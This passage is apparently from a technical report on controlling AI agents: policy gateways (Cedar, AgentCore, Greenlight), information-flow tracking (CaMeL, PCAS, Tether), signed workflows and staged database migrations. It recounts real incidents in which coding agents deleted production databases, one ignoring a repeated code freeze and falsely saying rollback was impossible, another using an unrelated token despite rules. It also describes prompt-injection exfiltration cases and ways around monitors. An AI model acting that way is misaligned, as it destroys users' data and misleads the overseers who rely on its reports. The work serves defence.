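OAP's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, and 99% of decisions took less than 77. These figures exclude network transit time. Evaluating the rules took about 15 milliseconds, and most of the rest went to fetching the passport and signing the decision. Local checks were slower, at 174 milliseconds, because each one started a new Python process. At 53 milliseconds, checking all forty steps of the billing repair would add about two seconds. According to Uchibeke, screening a call with a model takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer fixed rules.

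OAP also depends on the harness calling the hook every time, which Uchibeke treats as an assumption that the algorithm cannot prove. OAP evaluates each call separately, so several small transfers can add up to an amount that the policy would have refused as a single transfer.

### AgentCore Policy

Amazon's AgentCore Policy checks tool calls at a gateway against rules written in Cedar. It became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS News' *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a customer attaches a set of rules to a gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

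An administrator can write a rule directly in Cedar or describe it in English, such as allowing the user `refund-agent` to process refunds below $500. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and AWS checks the translation in two stages. The first compares it with a schema that describes the available tools and their parameters, and catches references to tools that don't exist. The second turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. If it finds any, the model uses them to correct its draft.

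Vague English still produces bad rules. AWS warns against "when the amount is reasonable", which contains no number to test, and "A or B and C", which has two readings. For the billing repair, "allow small changes to invoices" is also too vague, because a solver can't determine whether dropping a column counts as small.

The gateway also omits tools that the rules would always deny from the list it gives the model, mainly to save the agent from wasting turns on them. A model can still guess a hidden tool's name or read it in a log, so AWS's claim that a model can't call a tool it doesn't know exists is too strong. The gateway would deny such a call anyway.

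### How automated reasoning checks the rules

Testing tries a rule on particular requests, while automated reasoning treats the request as an unknown and uses a solver to check whether any possible request has a given property. The solver can find, for example, a permit rule that no request can satisfy, which means the rule never permits anything. AWS gives the example of a rule that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". The solver can also find a rule that permits every request for an action, or a `forbid` that completely overrides a `permit`.

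It can compare two versions of the rules as well. Let $A_{\text{old}}(q)$ and $A_{\text{new}}(q)$ be true when the old and new versions allow request $q$. The solver looks for a $q$ that satisfies

$$A_{\text{new}}(q) \wedge \neg A_{\text{old}}(q).$$

Policy analysis can check whether a new version of a policy allows any request that the old version refused. In AWS's example, a shop excludes limited-edition products from a bulk discount. An administrator edits the exclusion so that it applies only to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive", a change that a reviewer reading the edit could easily miss.

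AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on December 1, 2026, extends this checking to drafting a whole set of rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. A team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Greenlight then searches for conflicts and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. These include risky combinations of permissions, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). In the billing repair, the search might find that the agent can edit a deployment script that runs with wider permissions than the agent has.

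Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight then sends the approved rules to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Either one enforces the rules outside the harness. Greenlight can later propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity, but the team has to approve them.

Greenlight also considers the order of calls, which is harder than judging one call. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS built Dogwood, a separate language for rules about earlier actions, instead of extending Cedar because such rules could not use Cedar's analysis tools.

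### What a proof about rules leaves open

A proof about Greenlight's rules shows that they give an answer consistent with the stated property for every request that the model of the system can represent. For instance, a company could prove that no request with `drop_column` among its operations gets permission, whatever its other values are. The proof is valuable because no number of tests could establish this, but it holds only within the model. It therefore doesn't fully support the report in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) that Greenlight turns guidelines into "unbreakable rules" and that companies will have to test each rule only once.

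The proof does not establish that the facts in a request are true. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who points out that Greenlight's analysis takes tools' reports as given. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover that error. The billing gateway has a similar weakness in its parser. A migration could call a stored procedure that drops a column. If the parser lists only the call, the `forbid` rule does not match, and the gateway allows the migration even though the proof still holds.

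A related problem is that a rule about one spelling of a value does not cover others. Some databases treat `customers` and `Customers` as the same table, while Cedar treats them as different text. This mismatch is safe in a `permit` rule, because Cedar denies the unlisted spelling, but a `forbid` rule misses that spelling and the request goes through if a broader rule permits it. The gateway should therefore convert names to one form before Cedar checks them, and the company should write limits as short lists of what it permits wherever it can.

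Dickson also notes that some checks are inconclusive, and that Greenlight's permission check covers only the runtime and gateway that the customer names. It doesn't rule out the agent having access to a second gateway. A proof about the rules therefore can't replace Anderson's requirement that every request be checked.

The hardest gap to close is between the rules and what the company meant. Much of a company's policy is in old documents, undocumented exceptions and the memory of long-serving staff. For example, the finance team may never want anyone to change invoices from a closed tax year, but if nobody has written this down, Greenlight's model has nothing to draft the rule from, and the solver will find no conflicts among the remaining rules. Dickson thinks mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one. The finance team still has to read the rules,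 which is a good reason to write them in a language as plain as Cedar.

### Rules that the engine ignores

A mistake in a rule can remove a protection without any visible failure. Cedar's security guide states that Cedar ignores a policy for a decision if evaluating that policy produces an error. If the faulty policy is a `forbid`, the agent may be able to make calls the policy was meant to block. An error in a `permit` is easier to notice because the agent loses an ability and someone will probably complain.

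The example rules for the billing repair have this flaw. Suppose an update to the migration parser renames the `operations` field to `statements`. The `forbid` rule now refers to a missing field, so it produces an error and Cedar skips it. The `permit` rule reads only `tables` and still matches. The agent can then drop any column in the invoices table, although nobody has edited a rule.

Skipping has a reason behind it, since an engine that refused everything after any error would let one faulty rule stop every agent in the company. OAP makes the opposite choice. In the banking contest, it denied 173 requests because they were malformed or lacked required fields. For a production database, refusing is the better default, and the company can get the same effect in Cedar by rewriting the rule:

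```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"apply_migration",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has operations &&
  context.operations == ["add_column"]
};
```

This version refuses the migration if the field is missing or contains anything other than `add_column`. Along with its decision, Cedar returns a list of identifiers for any policies that produced errors, so as a second safeguard the gateway can refuse a call whenever that list is not empty.

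Checking rules against a schema catches many errors before deployment. AWS's *Policy create and update* shows AgentCore rejecting a rule that names a nonexistent tool. But the initial response indicates only that AWS is creating the policy, so the caller has to check the status later to see the failure. A deployment script that skips this check could report success for a `forbid` rule that never took effect.

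A setting can disable working rules too. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records decisions without enforcing them, and an administrator can apply it to one rule or to a gateway's whole policy engine. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine's setting overrides the setting on individual rules. If someone leaves the engine in this mode after a trial, the gateway blocks nothing, even though every rule is listed as active.

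### Rules that block too much

The rewritten rule is strict enough to block legitimate work. If the next repair requires adding an index to the invoices table to speed up a slow query, the gateway will refuse the change. The agent may then use its remaining turns looking for another way, and an engineer under pressure to get the invoices out may permit all migrations. To reduce wasted turns, OAP returns a reason with each denial so the agent can report what it lacks.

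Log-only mode lets a company try a rule on real traffic. AgentCore counts the requests where the rule would have changed the decision. A count of zero means the rule would not have blocked anything during the trial, but a short trial can miss rare legitimate calls. If a rule wrongly blocks 1% of calls, a trial with 300 independent calls has about a 5% chance of including none of those calls. AgentCore compares each log-only rule with the active rules but not with other log-only rules, so a company that plans to introduce two rules together won't see their combined effect.

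The same mode helps set the threshold for a model-based score. AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks, then comparing them with examples that people have labelled harmless or malicious.

Traffic from ordinary days will contain few of the calls that the rules exist to stop, so the company also needs a fixed set of test calls. For the billing gateway, with the rewritten rule in place, it could include these:

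| Test call | Expected result | Fault that a different result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column to `invoices` | Allow | The rules block necessary work |
| Add a column to `customers` | Deny | A `permit` rule is too broad |
| Drop a column from `invoices` | Deny | The `forbid` rule is missing, faulty or only logging |
| Add a column, with `operations` left out | Deny | A missing fact disables a rule |
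| Contact the migration service directly | No connection | There is a route around the gateway |

The company can run these calls against a test copy of the gateway whenever the rules, the parser or the tools change. The live gateway needs its own test, because its settings may differ from the copy's. One safe test is a migration that tries to drop a column that doesn't exist. If the rule is in force, the gateway refuses the call. If it isn't, the call reaches the database, which returns an error and leaves the invoices unchanged.

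## Policies over sequences of actions and flows of data

The gateway checks each tool call against its Cedar rules separately, so two permitted calls can still do harm together. Suppose the billing fault affects only some customers, and the engineer widens the agent's permissions so it can read their records. The agent traces the fault to an open-source database library and posts a bug report on the library's public issue tracker. The company allows the agent to read the records and to post the report, but if the report quotes a customer's record, the agent has published private data.

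### What the engine has to remember

When the agent asks to post, the policy engine needs to know whether the agent has already read customer records. A state machine with two states is enough to express the rule:

| Current state | Agent reads customer records | Agent posts outside the company | Harness discards the conversation and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow | Stay in Clean |
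| Exposed | Allow | Deny | Move to Clean |

The order of the calls now matters because the agent may post a report before reading records but not after. The engine has to store only one bit, which the gateway could store instead and pass to Cedar as another fact about the request.

That bit must survive a restart. If the gateway keeps it only in memory and restarts during the task, the agent returns to the Clean state while the customer records are still in its conversation. Other rules require storing more than one bit. A limit on total refunds needs a running sum, and a rule that tests must pass before a migration needs a record of which version passed.

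The two-state rule also blocks every later report, even one with no customer data. A more precise rule has to track where the data goes.

### Labels and clearances

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label wherever data leaves the system. A typical label combines a confidentiality level, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, with an integrity level of Trusted or Untrusted. An administrator assigns the initial labels by source, for example by marking everything in the customer table as Sensitive.

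Data that a program or model derives from several inputs gets the most restrictive value of each part. If the inputs have labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the output's label is

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n,$$

where $\sqcup$, called the join, picks the more restrictive value. Each destination $d$ has a clearance $c(d)$, the most restrictive label it may receive. The engine allows the transfer only if $\ell_{\text{out}} \sqsubseteq c(d)$, which means that no part of the label exceeds the clearance.

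In the billing repair, the agent reads the library's documentation and one customer's record, then summarizes in one sentence that the library fails when a company name contains an apostrophe.

| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Library documentation | Public | Trusted |
| Customer record | Sensitive | Untrusted, because the customer typed the name |
| Agent's summary | Sensitive | Untrusted |
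| Clearance of the public issue tracker | Public | Untrusted |

The agent's bug report is correct, but its summary is labeled Sensitive and the tracker accepts only Public data, so the engine blocks the post. The summary identifies nobody, but the engine cannot determine this from the label.

The agent could reproduce the fault in a new conversation, using an invented company name, and write the report from that. Or a person could read the summary and relabel it, which is called declassification. Some systems automatically relax the check for answers with few possible values, such as yes or no, because each answer reveals little. But twenty yes-or-no answers can reveal twenty bits, enough to single out one customer among a million.

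Integrity labels create a similar problem for the repair. The agent diagnosed the fault from untrusted log lines, so its migration is Untrusted too. A rule that accepts only Trusted migrations would stop the attack, but it would also block the repair until somebody reviewed the migration and raised its label.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The summary became unusable because a single model had read everything. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

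1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside data. It writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs to extract something from a text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable.
4. Each variable carries a list of its sources and of who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy function checks these lists and allows or denies the call.

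A hostile log line can change the value of a variable, but it cannot add a tool call to the plan. The checks in the last step are still necessary because a changed value, such as a different email address, can make an otherwise correct plan harmful.

CaMeL requires the privileged model to plan the billing repair without reading the log. The plan can include branches for predictable faults, but debugging mostly means choosing each step after seeing the result of the last one. CaMeL is much better suited to tasks whose steps can be planned in advance, such as "send Friday's invoice totals to the finance team".

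In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against injected instructions, CaMeL greatly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini also stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks.

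All three comparisons come from researchers with a competing design, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak planner by current standards. AgentDojo's attacks are also dated. *APPA* (2026) omits the benchmark because frontier models resist its injections without any defence, so a perfect score is now weak evidence that a defence works. *APPA* also suggests that recovery plans could restore some of the lost work. Its agent receives a plan for recovering after a block, and without those plans it completed only 35% of a set of long office tasks.

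CaMeL's tracking has gaps as well. Garby and colleagues adapt a classic example, which in the billing case would look like this:

```python
check = True
overdue = True
if customer.debt > 0:
    check = False
if check:
    overdue = False
if overdue:
    post("yes")
```

When the customer owes money, the program skips the line `overdue = False`. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on a branch that the program takes, so `overdue` stays Public even though its value reveals the debt, and CaMeL allows the post. An outside attacker would find this hard to exploit, since the privileged model writes the program without reading hostile text. The loop that retries a plan after a block can also leak data. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

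Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels forward and each relaxation is an explicit instruction reviewers can find. They proved its guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their agent matched CaMeL's banking results without policy checks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues instead check CaMeL's plan before it runs. They convert the program into a finite-state machine and test it against rules about order, such as "confirm the alert before isolating the machine". If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the model repairs the plan. The method can also enforce rules that something must eventually happen, such as a log check after every migration. A monitor that watches a run in progress cannot enforce such rules, because the missing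 step could still come later. The method only approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### PCAS: tracing what an action depends on

An agent that chooses its actions as it runs needs a policy engine that tracks its history. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAS, which records every message, tool call and result as a node in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events that depend on it. Before an action, PCAS follows the arrows backwards to collect everything that could have influenced it, across several agents if necessary.

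Its policy language derives from Datalog, in which rules produce new facts from known ones. The bug-report rule could read:

```text
Exposed(id) :- ToolResult(id, "read_customer", args).
Exposed(id) :- Exposed(source), Depends(id, source).
Denied(a)   :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "post_bug_report"),
               Current(id), Exposed(id).
```

The first line marks the result of reading a customer record. The second marks everything that depends on a marked event, directly or through a chain of any length. The third blocks a bug report if the agent's current message is marked. Datalog allows this kind of recursion and still guarantees that each evaluation finishes, which matters because every action has to wait for the check.

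In a test of prompt injection, a file contained an instruction to email secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent, using GPT-4.1-mini, obeyed in all five trials when only its prompt forbade this. The email was not sent in any of 15 trials across three PCAS configurations. In every setup, the agent could still send a harmless quarterly summary to a colleague.

The better-known result comes from airline and retail customer service, where PCAS raised "policy compliance" from 48% to 93%. Palumbo and colleagues ran six tasks five times each on three frontier models, so each figure comes from 90 trials (43 successes without PCAS and 84 with it). They chose each task to provoke a particular violation, so the 48% does not estimate compliance in ordinary work. The 93% is a task success rate, and none of the six failures with PCAS broke a rule. GPT-5.2, for example, picked a wrong payment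 method or left out a passenger. PCAS added about 20% to the running time and slightly lowered the cost, because the agents no longer needed a long policy document in their prompts.

Some of these rules depend on facts that software has to extract from conversation. A customer who first says "accidental booking" and later "change of plans" is refused only if a helper function has recorded the original reason correctly. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives each uncertain fact a probability and carries the probabilities through a Datalog graph. A company would have to choose how likely a leak must be before the engine blocks the action.

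### Tether: following data through shell commands

PCAS depends on knowing what each tool does. A shell breaks that assumption, as an example in Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrates. An agent may read a sensitive inventory, `data/servers.csv`, and may upload harmless reports to GitHub:

1. The agent uploads `scratch/report.txt`, a harmless report.
2. The agent runs `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`, which replaces the report with the inventory.
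3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command again.

The engine should allow the first upload and refuse the second. If the agent copies files with a typed tool, `CopyFile`, the request includes the source and the destination, so a rule can block the upload of a file that the agent copied from the inventory. Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about earlier actions, can express this rule with a default look-back window of 24 hours.

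With a shell tool, the engine receives only a string. A Dogwood rule can look for the exact text of that `cp` command in the history, but `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` has the same effect and doesn't match. Even with typed tools, a copy through an intermediate file needs a second rule, and a third copy needs another. With $m$ kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to $k$ copies takes

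$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. For three kinds of action and four copies, that is $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$. AWS's Strands Box sandbox narrows the gap by recording the files that its built-in shell commands read and write, but it does not record them for other programs such as `tar`.

Tether, from Google DeepMind and other Google researchers, puts a label on each file and copies the label along with the data, so one rule covers a chain of any length. It handles each command as follows:

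1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so changes do not yet reach the real files. A proxy holds outgoing requests.
2. It records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks these actions against the policy and the current labels.
4. If the policy allows them all, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

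When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This catches hidden copies but also causes some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that the policy engine behaves as intended. For example, a new permissive rule can never override a denial, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of their test policy for runs of any length, including that Secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs don't cover the translation of system calls into the 11 kinds of action, so the researchers tested it with random workflows and with an AI agent told to get around the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the faults it found.

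They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a model as the judge.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

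The 100% covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. By the researchers' count, 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other required judging content, such as whether an edit to a permitted source file was malicious. The team also refined its policy on benchmark runs, so a new company should expect more false alarms. Attacks are rare in practice, and if one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would block about 46 harmless runs for each attack it stopped. Some false alarms came from commands such as `grep -r`, which opens every file in a directory, so the agent appears to have read the secret ones.

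The billing repair is largely database work, but Tether does not yet model database queries or background processes. It can block them or ask a person. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for the delay Tether adds. They say their tracing tool, `strace`, has significant overhead and slowed the experiments, and they suggest a faster kernel-based tracer.

### Watching from the tool interface and from the kernel

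The best place to observe the billing agent depends on the action:

| Action | Record at the tool interface | Record in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the migration | The table and the operation | Encrypted bytes sent to an address |
| Run `repair.py` | One command | Every file opened, program started and address contacted |
| Run the tests | The stated purpose | Dozens of deleted files, with no reason given |

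A tool call's name, arguments and place in the conversation indicate its purpose, but the call does not include the child processes that a script starts. Kernel records include those processes and their effects but do not show their purpose, so a test that clears its temporary files produces the same deletions as an attack. AEGIS, which monitors agents through the kernel, and Tether both have this limit.

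The company can join the two records by having the harness give each tool call an identifier and the sandbox attach it to every process that the call starts. The engine can then compare each call's stated purpose with its effects. Running the billing tests is a reason to delete temporary files and contact the test database, but not to contact an unknown server.

### Authenticated Workflows: signing the history

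A rule about earlier actions is only as reliable as the record of those actions. If the migration service requires a passed test, a compromised harness could falsely report one. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose signing each operation at four boundaries: prompts going into the model, calls to tools, data coming in, and the context that persists between turns.

The sender signs the arguments together with the name of the policy that applies. The receiver verifies the signature, fetches the named policy and evaluates the request. When a step finishes, the service signs a statement that the step is complete, and a later rule can require that statement. The paper calls this an attestation, though it certifies a completed step and not the software on a machine. In the billing repair, the test server would sign the hash of migration 212 after the tests passed, and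 the migration service would refuse any migration without such a signature.

The system links the history entries by hash, much as measured boot does with measurements, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It uses a sequence number to detect replayed requests.

Rajagopalan and Rao set out seven lemmas, among them that every accepted request has a valid signature, that combining policies can only narrow permissions, and that their four boundaries cover all access to resources. The proofs are short prose arguments, unlike the computer-checked ones for Tether. They rest on three assumptions:

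- Attackers cannot break the cryptography.
- The central services that store keys, policies and logs are trustworthy.
- The enforcement code runs correctly, and operations cannot go around it.

The last assumption covers much of what a company would want proved. If `repair.py` can open its own connection to a service that doesn't check signatures, the lemmas do not apply. A valid signature or token doesn't stop an agent that obeys the hostile log line; only the policy can. In this design, a missing policy adds no restriction, so deleting a policy file could loosen the rules without causing an error.

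The system blocked every attack in 174 test cases with no false alarms. However, the cases are variations on 11 attack patterns that the designers chose, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which has a commercial interest in the result. The speed figures are easier to accept. Signing took about 0.1 milliseconds and verifying slightly less, so a check that didn't use a model took less than one millisecond.

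### When several agents share the work

Rules that work for a single agent can fail when a task is divided between agents. If one agent reads customer records and another posts bug reports, an engine with a separate state machine for each agent detects no violation, even when the first agent passes its notes to the second.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the data to the outside address. Each agent followed its own rules, but the data lost its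 label when it became part of an instruction.

As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a benchmark run with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the measured benefit came from protecting the agents individually, although an attacker who knew about the remaining gap could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the researchers found the loss modest with the strongest models.

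Agents that run at the same time add a timing problem. One agent might copy customer data into a shared file just after the engine has approved another agent's upload of that file. The engine has to check the label and send the contents as a single step, or upload a fixed copy of the version it checked. The agents also need to share one store of labels. If that store is unavailable, the engine should refuse uploads because it can no longer check which files are safe.

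### Who writes the policies

Someone has to translate the company's intentions into labels and rules. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their Datalog with help from Claude Code and reviewed it by hand. Sistla and colleagues had a model propose a policy, tried it on recorded runs, checked it against their seven properties and repeated the cycle. They note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux system of mandatory access rules, took about five years. Uchibeke describes AgentGuardian, which learns its rules from records of past runs. Learned rules may adapt to new situations, but they can also permit bad practices if those were common in past runs, such as pasting customer names into bug reports.

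Rajagopalan and Rao try to reduce the number of policies by letting teams inherit them from departments, and departments from the company. They estimate that $M$ users and $N$ resources need about $\log M + N$ policies instead of $M \times N$ rules. However, $\log M$ counts only the layers above one user, and each group within a layer might need its own policy. With 4,096 users in groups of 16, there are three layers but $1 + 16 + 256 = 273$ groups.

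For the billing repair, the finance team should label the invoice fields, because it knows which are confidential, and the engineers should label the tools, because they know which send data outside the company. Neither group can easily judge a complete rule set such as Tether's test policy, which has 24 rules and long lists of exempt paths. But a privacy officer could confirm one sentence, such as "customer records never leave the company", and the engineers could then use Lean to check whether the 24 rules guarantee it.

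## Changing production systems: previews, approval and undo

A sandbox protects the systems outside it, but the billing agent's job is to change one of those systems. If the company keeps the agent away from the invoices table, customers still get no invoices. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that containers work less well when users want the agent to change their own environment, and that isolation can't ensure the result matches what the user meant. The gateway's rules limit which migrations the agent may submit, but a permitted migration can still fill a column with wrong values or block the table for ten minutes. The company therefore has to control how each change reaches production and be able to undo it.

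### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gives a first-hand account. The development and production versions of the application shared a database, so the agent could write to production data. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After some queries returned no results, the agent deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

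The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The database accepted the commands because the agent's connection had permission to run them. Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze on July 20. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a post in which he concluded that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback covered database changes, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. An engineer in the same position should follow a tested recovery procedure, whatever the agent reports about the damage.

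Within 72 hours, Replit announced separate development and production databases, one-click restore and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze, but separating the databases addresses the main fault. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy.

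The agent can still affect production indirectly. When the user publishes the application, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to production, so a column that the agent dropped in development can disappear from the live data too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a migrated copy and waits for the user's approval, but this protection depends largely on whether the user reads the warning.

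### A deletion through a forgotten token

In April 2026, an AI agent working in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database, although the two environments were separate. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete production data.

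Rental customers arrived the next morning to collect cars that PocketOS had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab writes that users who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which scripts and agents use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and recovered all of PocketOS's data.

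Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or project and blames a token creation page that made the right choice hard to see. Neither disputes that a token for managing domains could delete a database.

Separate databases would have prevented the loss at Replit. PocketOS had separate environments but lacked a token with narrow permissions and a delay before deletion. Instructions failed in both cases. Cursor's rules, for example, told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

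### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a later action can return the system to its earlier state. It is compensable if a later action can offset its effect without erasing it. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

| Action in the billing repair | Class | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | Reversible | Restore the previous version |
| Add an empty column | Reversible until something writes to it | Drop the column |
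| Charge a late fee twice | Compensable | Refund one fee and send an apology |
| Email a wrong invoice | Compensable at best | Send a correction |
| Drop a column without a saved copy | Irreversible | None |
| Publish customer records | Irreversible | None |

Preparation can make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. Patil and colleagues suggest that the software around an agent keep a copy of each email before deleting it, so that the user can restore it. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that deleting a server with customer data may be final if nobody took a snapshot beforehand, and that no preparation can undo a recipient's having read an email. Damage can also spread, as when corrupted data triggers other systems before anyone notices.

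An action can become harder to reverse as time passes. A deleted Railway volume can be recovered for 48 hours, and a deleted Replit production database for seven days. In the billing repair, the company can safely drop a new column on the first morning, but by the evening the column may hold values that exist nowhere else.

Compensation needs planning because one task may require several offsetting steps. Database engineers use a pattern called a saga, in which every step has a matching compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates the third, then the second, then the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies compensation to AI agents. A compensating step can fail or run twice, so a refund should carry an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeat.

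### Taking the migration through stages

Suppose the billing service's new code records tax exemptions in a column called `exemption_code`, which the invoices table lacks. The old code used a column called `exempt_reason`. The agent proposes a migration that adds the new column and drops the old one. The company could handle it in six stages:

1. The migration service shows a preview that lists every statement and the tables affected. The engineer sees the dropped column even if the agent's summary omits it.
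2. The service runs the migration and the tests on a recent copy of production. The copy contains real customer data, so the agent receives only the results.
3. The engineer approves the new column and postpones the drop.
4. The service adds the column, and the company sends 1% of invoices through the new code.
5. A monitor that the agent can't edit compares those invoices with what the old code would have produced.
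6. If the totals match, the company moves the remaining invoices to the new code. Otherwise, it returns the 1% to the old code.

Copying a database can be quick. Neon, a database company that has worked with Replit, can create a branch of a database as it was at a chosen moment without duplicating all the data. Anything written to the branch stays out of production.

The company can't roll out the column gradually, because every row of a table has the same columns. It can limit only the code that uses the column, and a small trial may contain none of the invoices that a fault affects. Suppose the company issues 20,000 invoices a day and runs the trial on 1% of them, or 200. A day's trial would miss a fault that affects one invoice in fifty with probability $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$. It would produce about four wrong invoices, compared with 400 in a full release. A one-hour trial would contain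 only about eight invoices and would miss the same fault 85% of the time. To find faults that appear only at the end of a tax year, the company would need to test the code on old data.

### Why restoring the code is not enough

If the company drops the `exempt_reason` column on the first day and then finds a fault in the new code, it can reinstall the old code in minutes, but that code reads the deleted column. Adding the column again doesn't restore its data, so every exempt customer then appears to owe tax.

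The company can avoid this by making the drop a separate and much later change:

| Stage | Columns in the table | Code in use | Can the company return to the old code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new column | Both | Old | Yes |
| Copy the old values across | Both | Old | Yes |
| Release the new code, which writes to both columns | Both | New | Yes |
| Stop writing to the old column | Both | New | Only for older invoices |
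| Drop the old column | New only | New | No |

Without writes to both columns, the old code would find no exemption on any invoice issued since the release. Renaming a column carries the same risk. Replit warns that the data is dropped unless the user confirms the rename during publishing.

A database backup can bring the column back, but restoring the whole database also erases later changes. If the company drops the column at 2 p.m. and notices the mistake at 5 p.m., restoring everything to 1:59 p.m. would erase three hours of invoices. The engineer should instead restore the earlier state into a separate database and copy only the column's values back, matching them by invoice number. Invoices created after 2 p.m. have no old value to recover.

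### What a copy can miss

A migration that runs well on a copy can still stop a busy database. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) gives a common example from Postgres. A change to a table waits for a slow reporting query to finish, and every new query on that table waits behind the change. If the report takes ten minutes and fifty queries arrive each second, 30,000 queries will be waiting by the end. If the migration instead gave up after two seconds and tried again later, each attempt would delay about 100 queries. A test on a quiet copy would not reveal the problem because no reporting query is running there.

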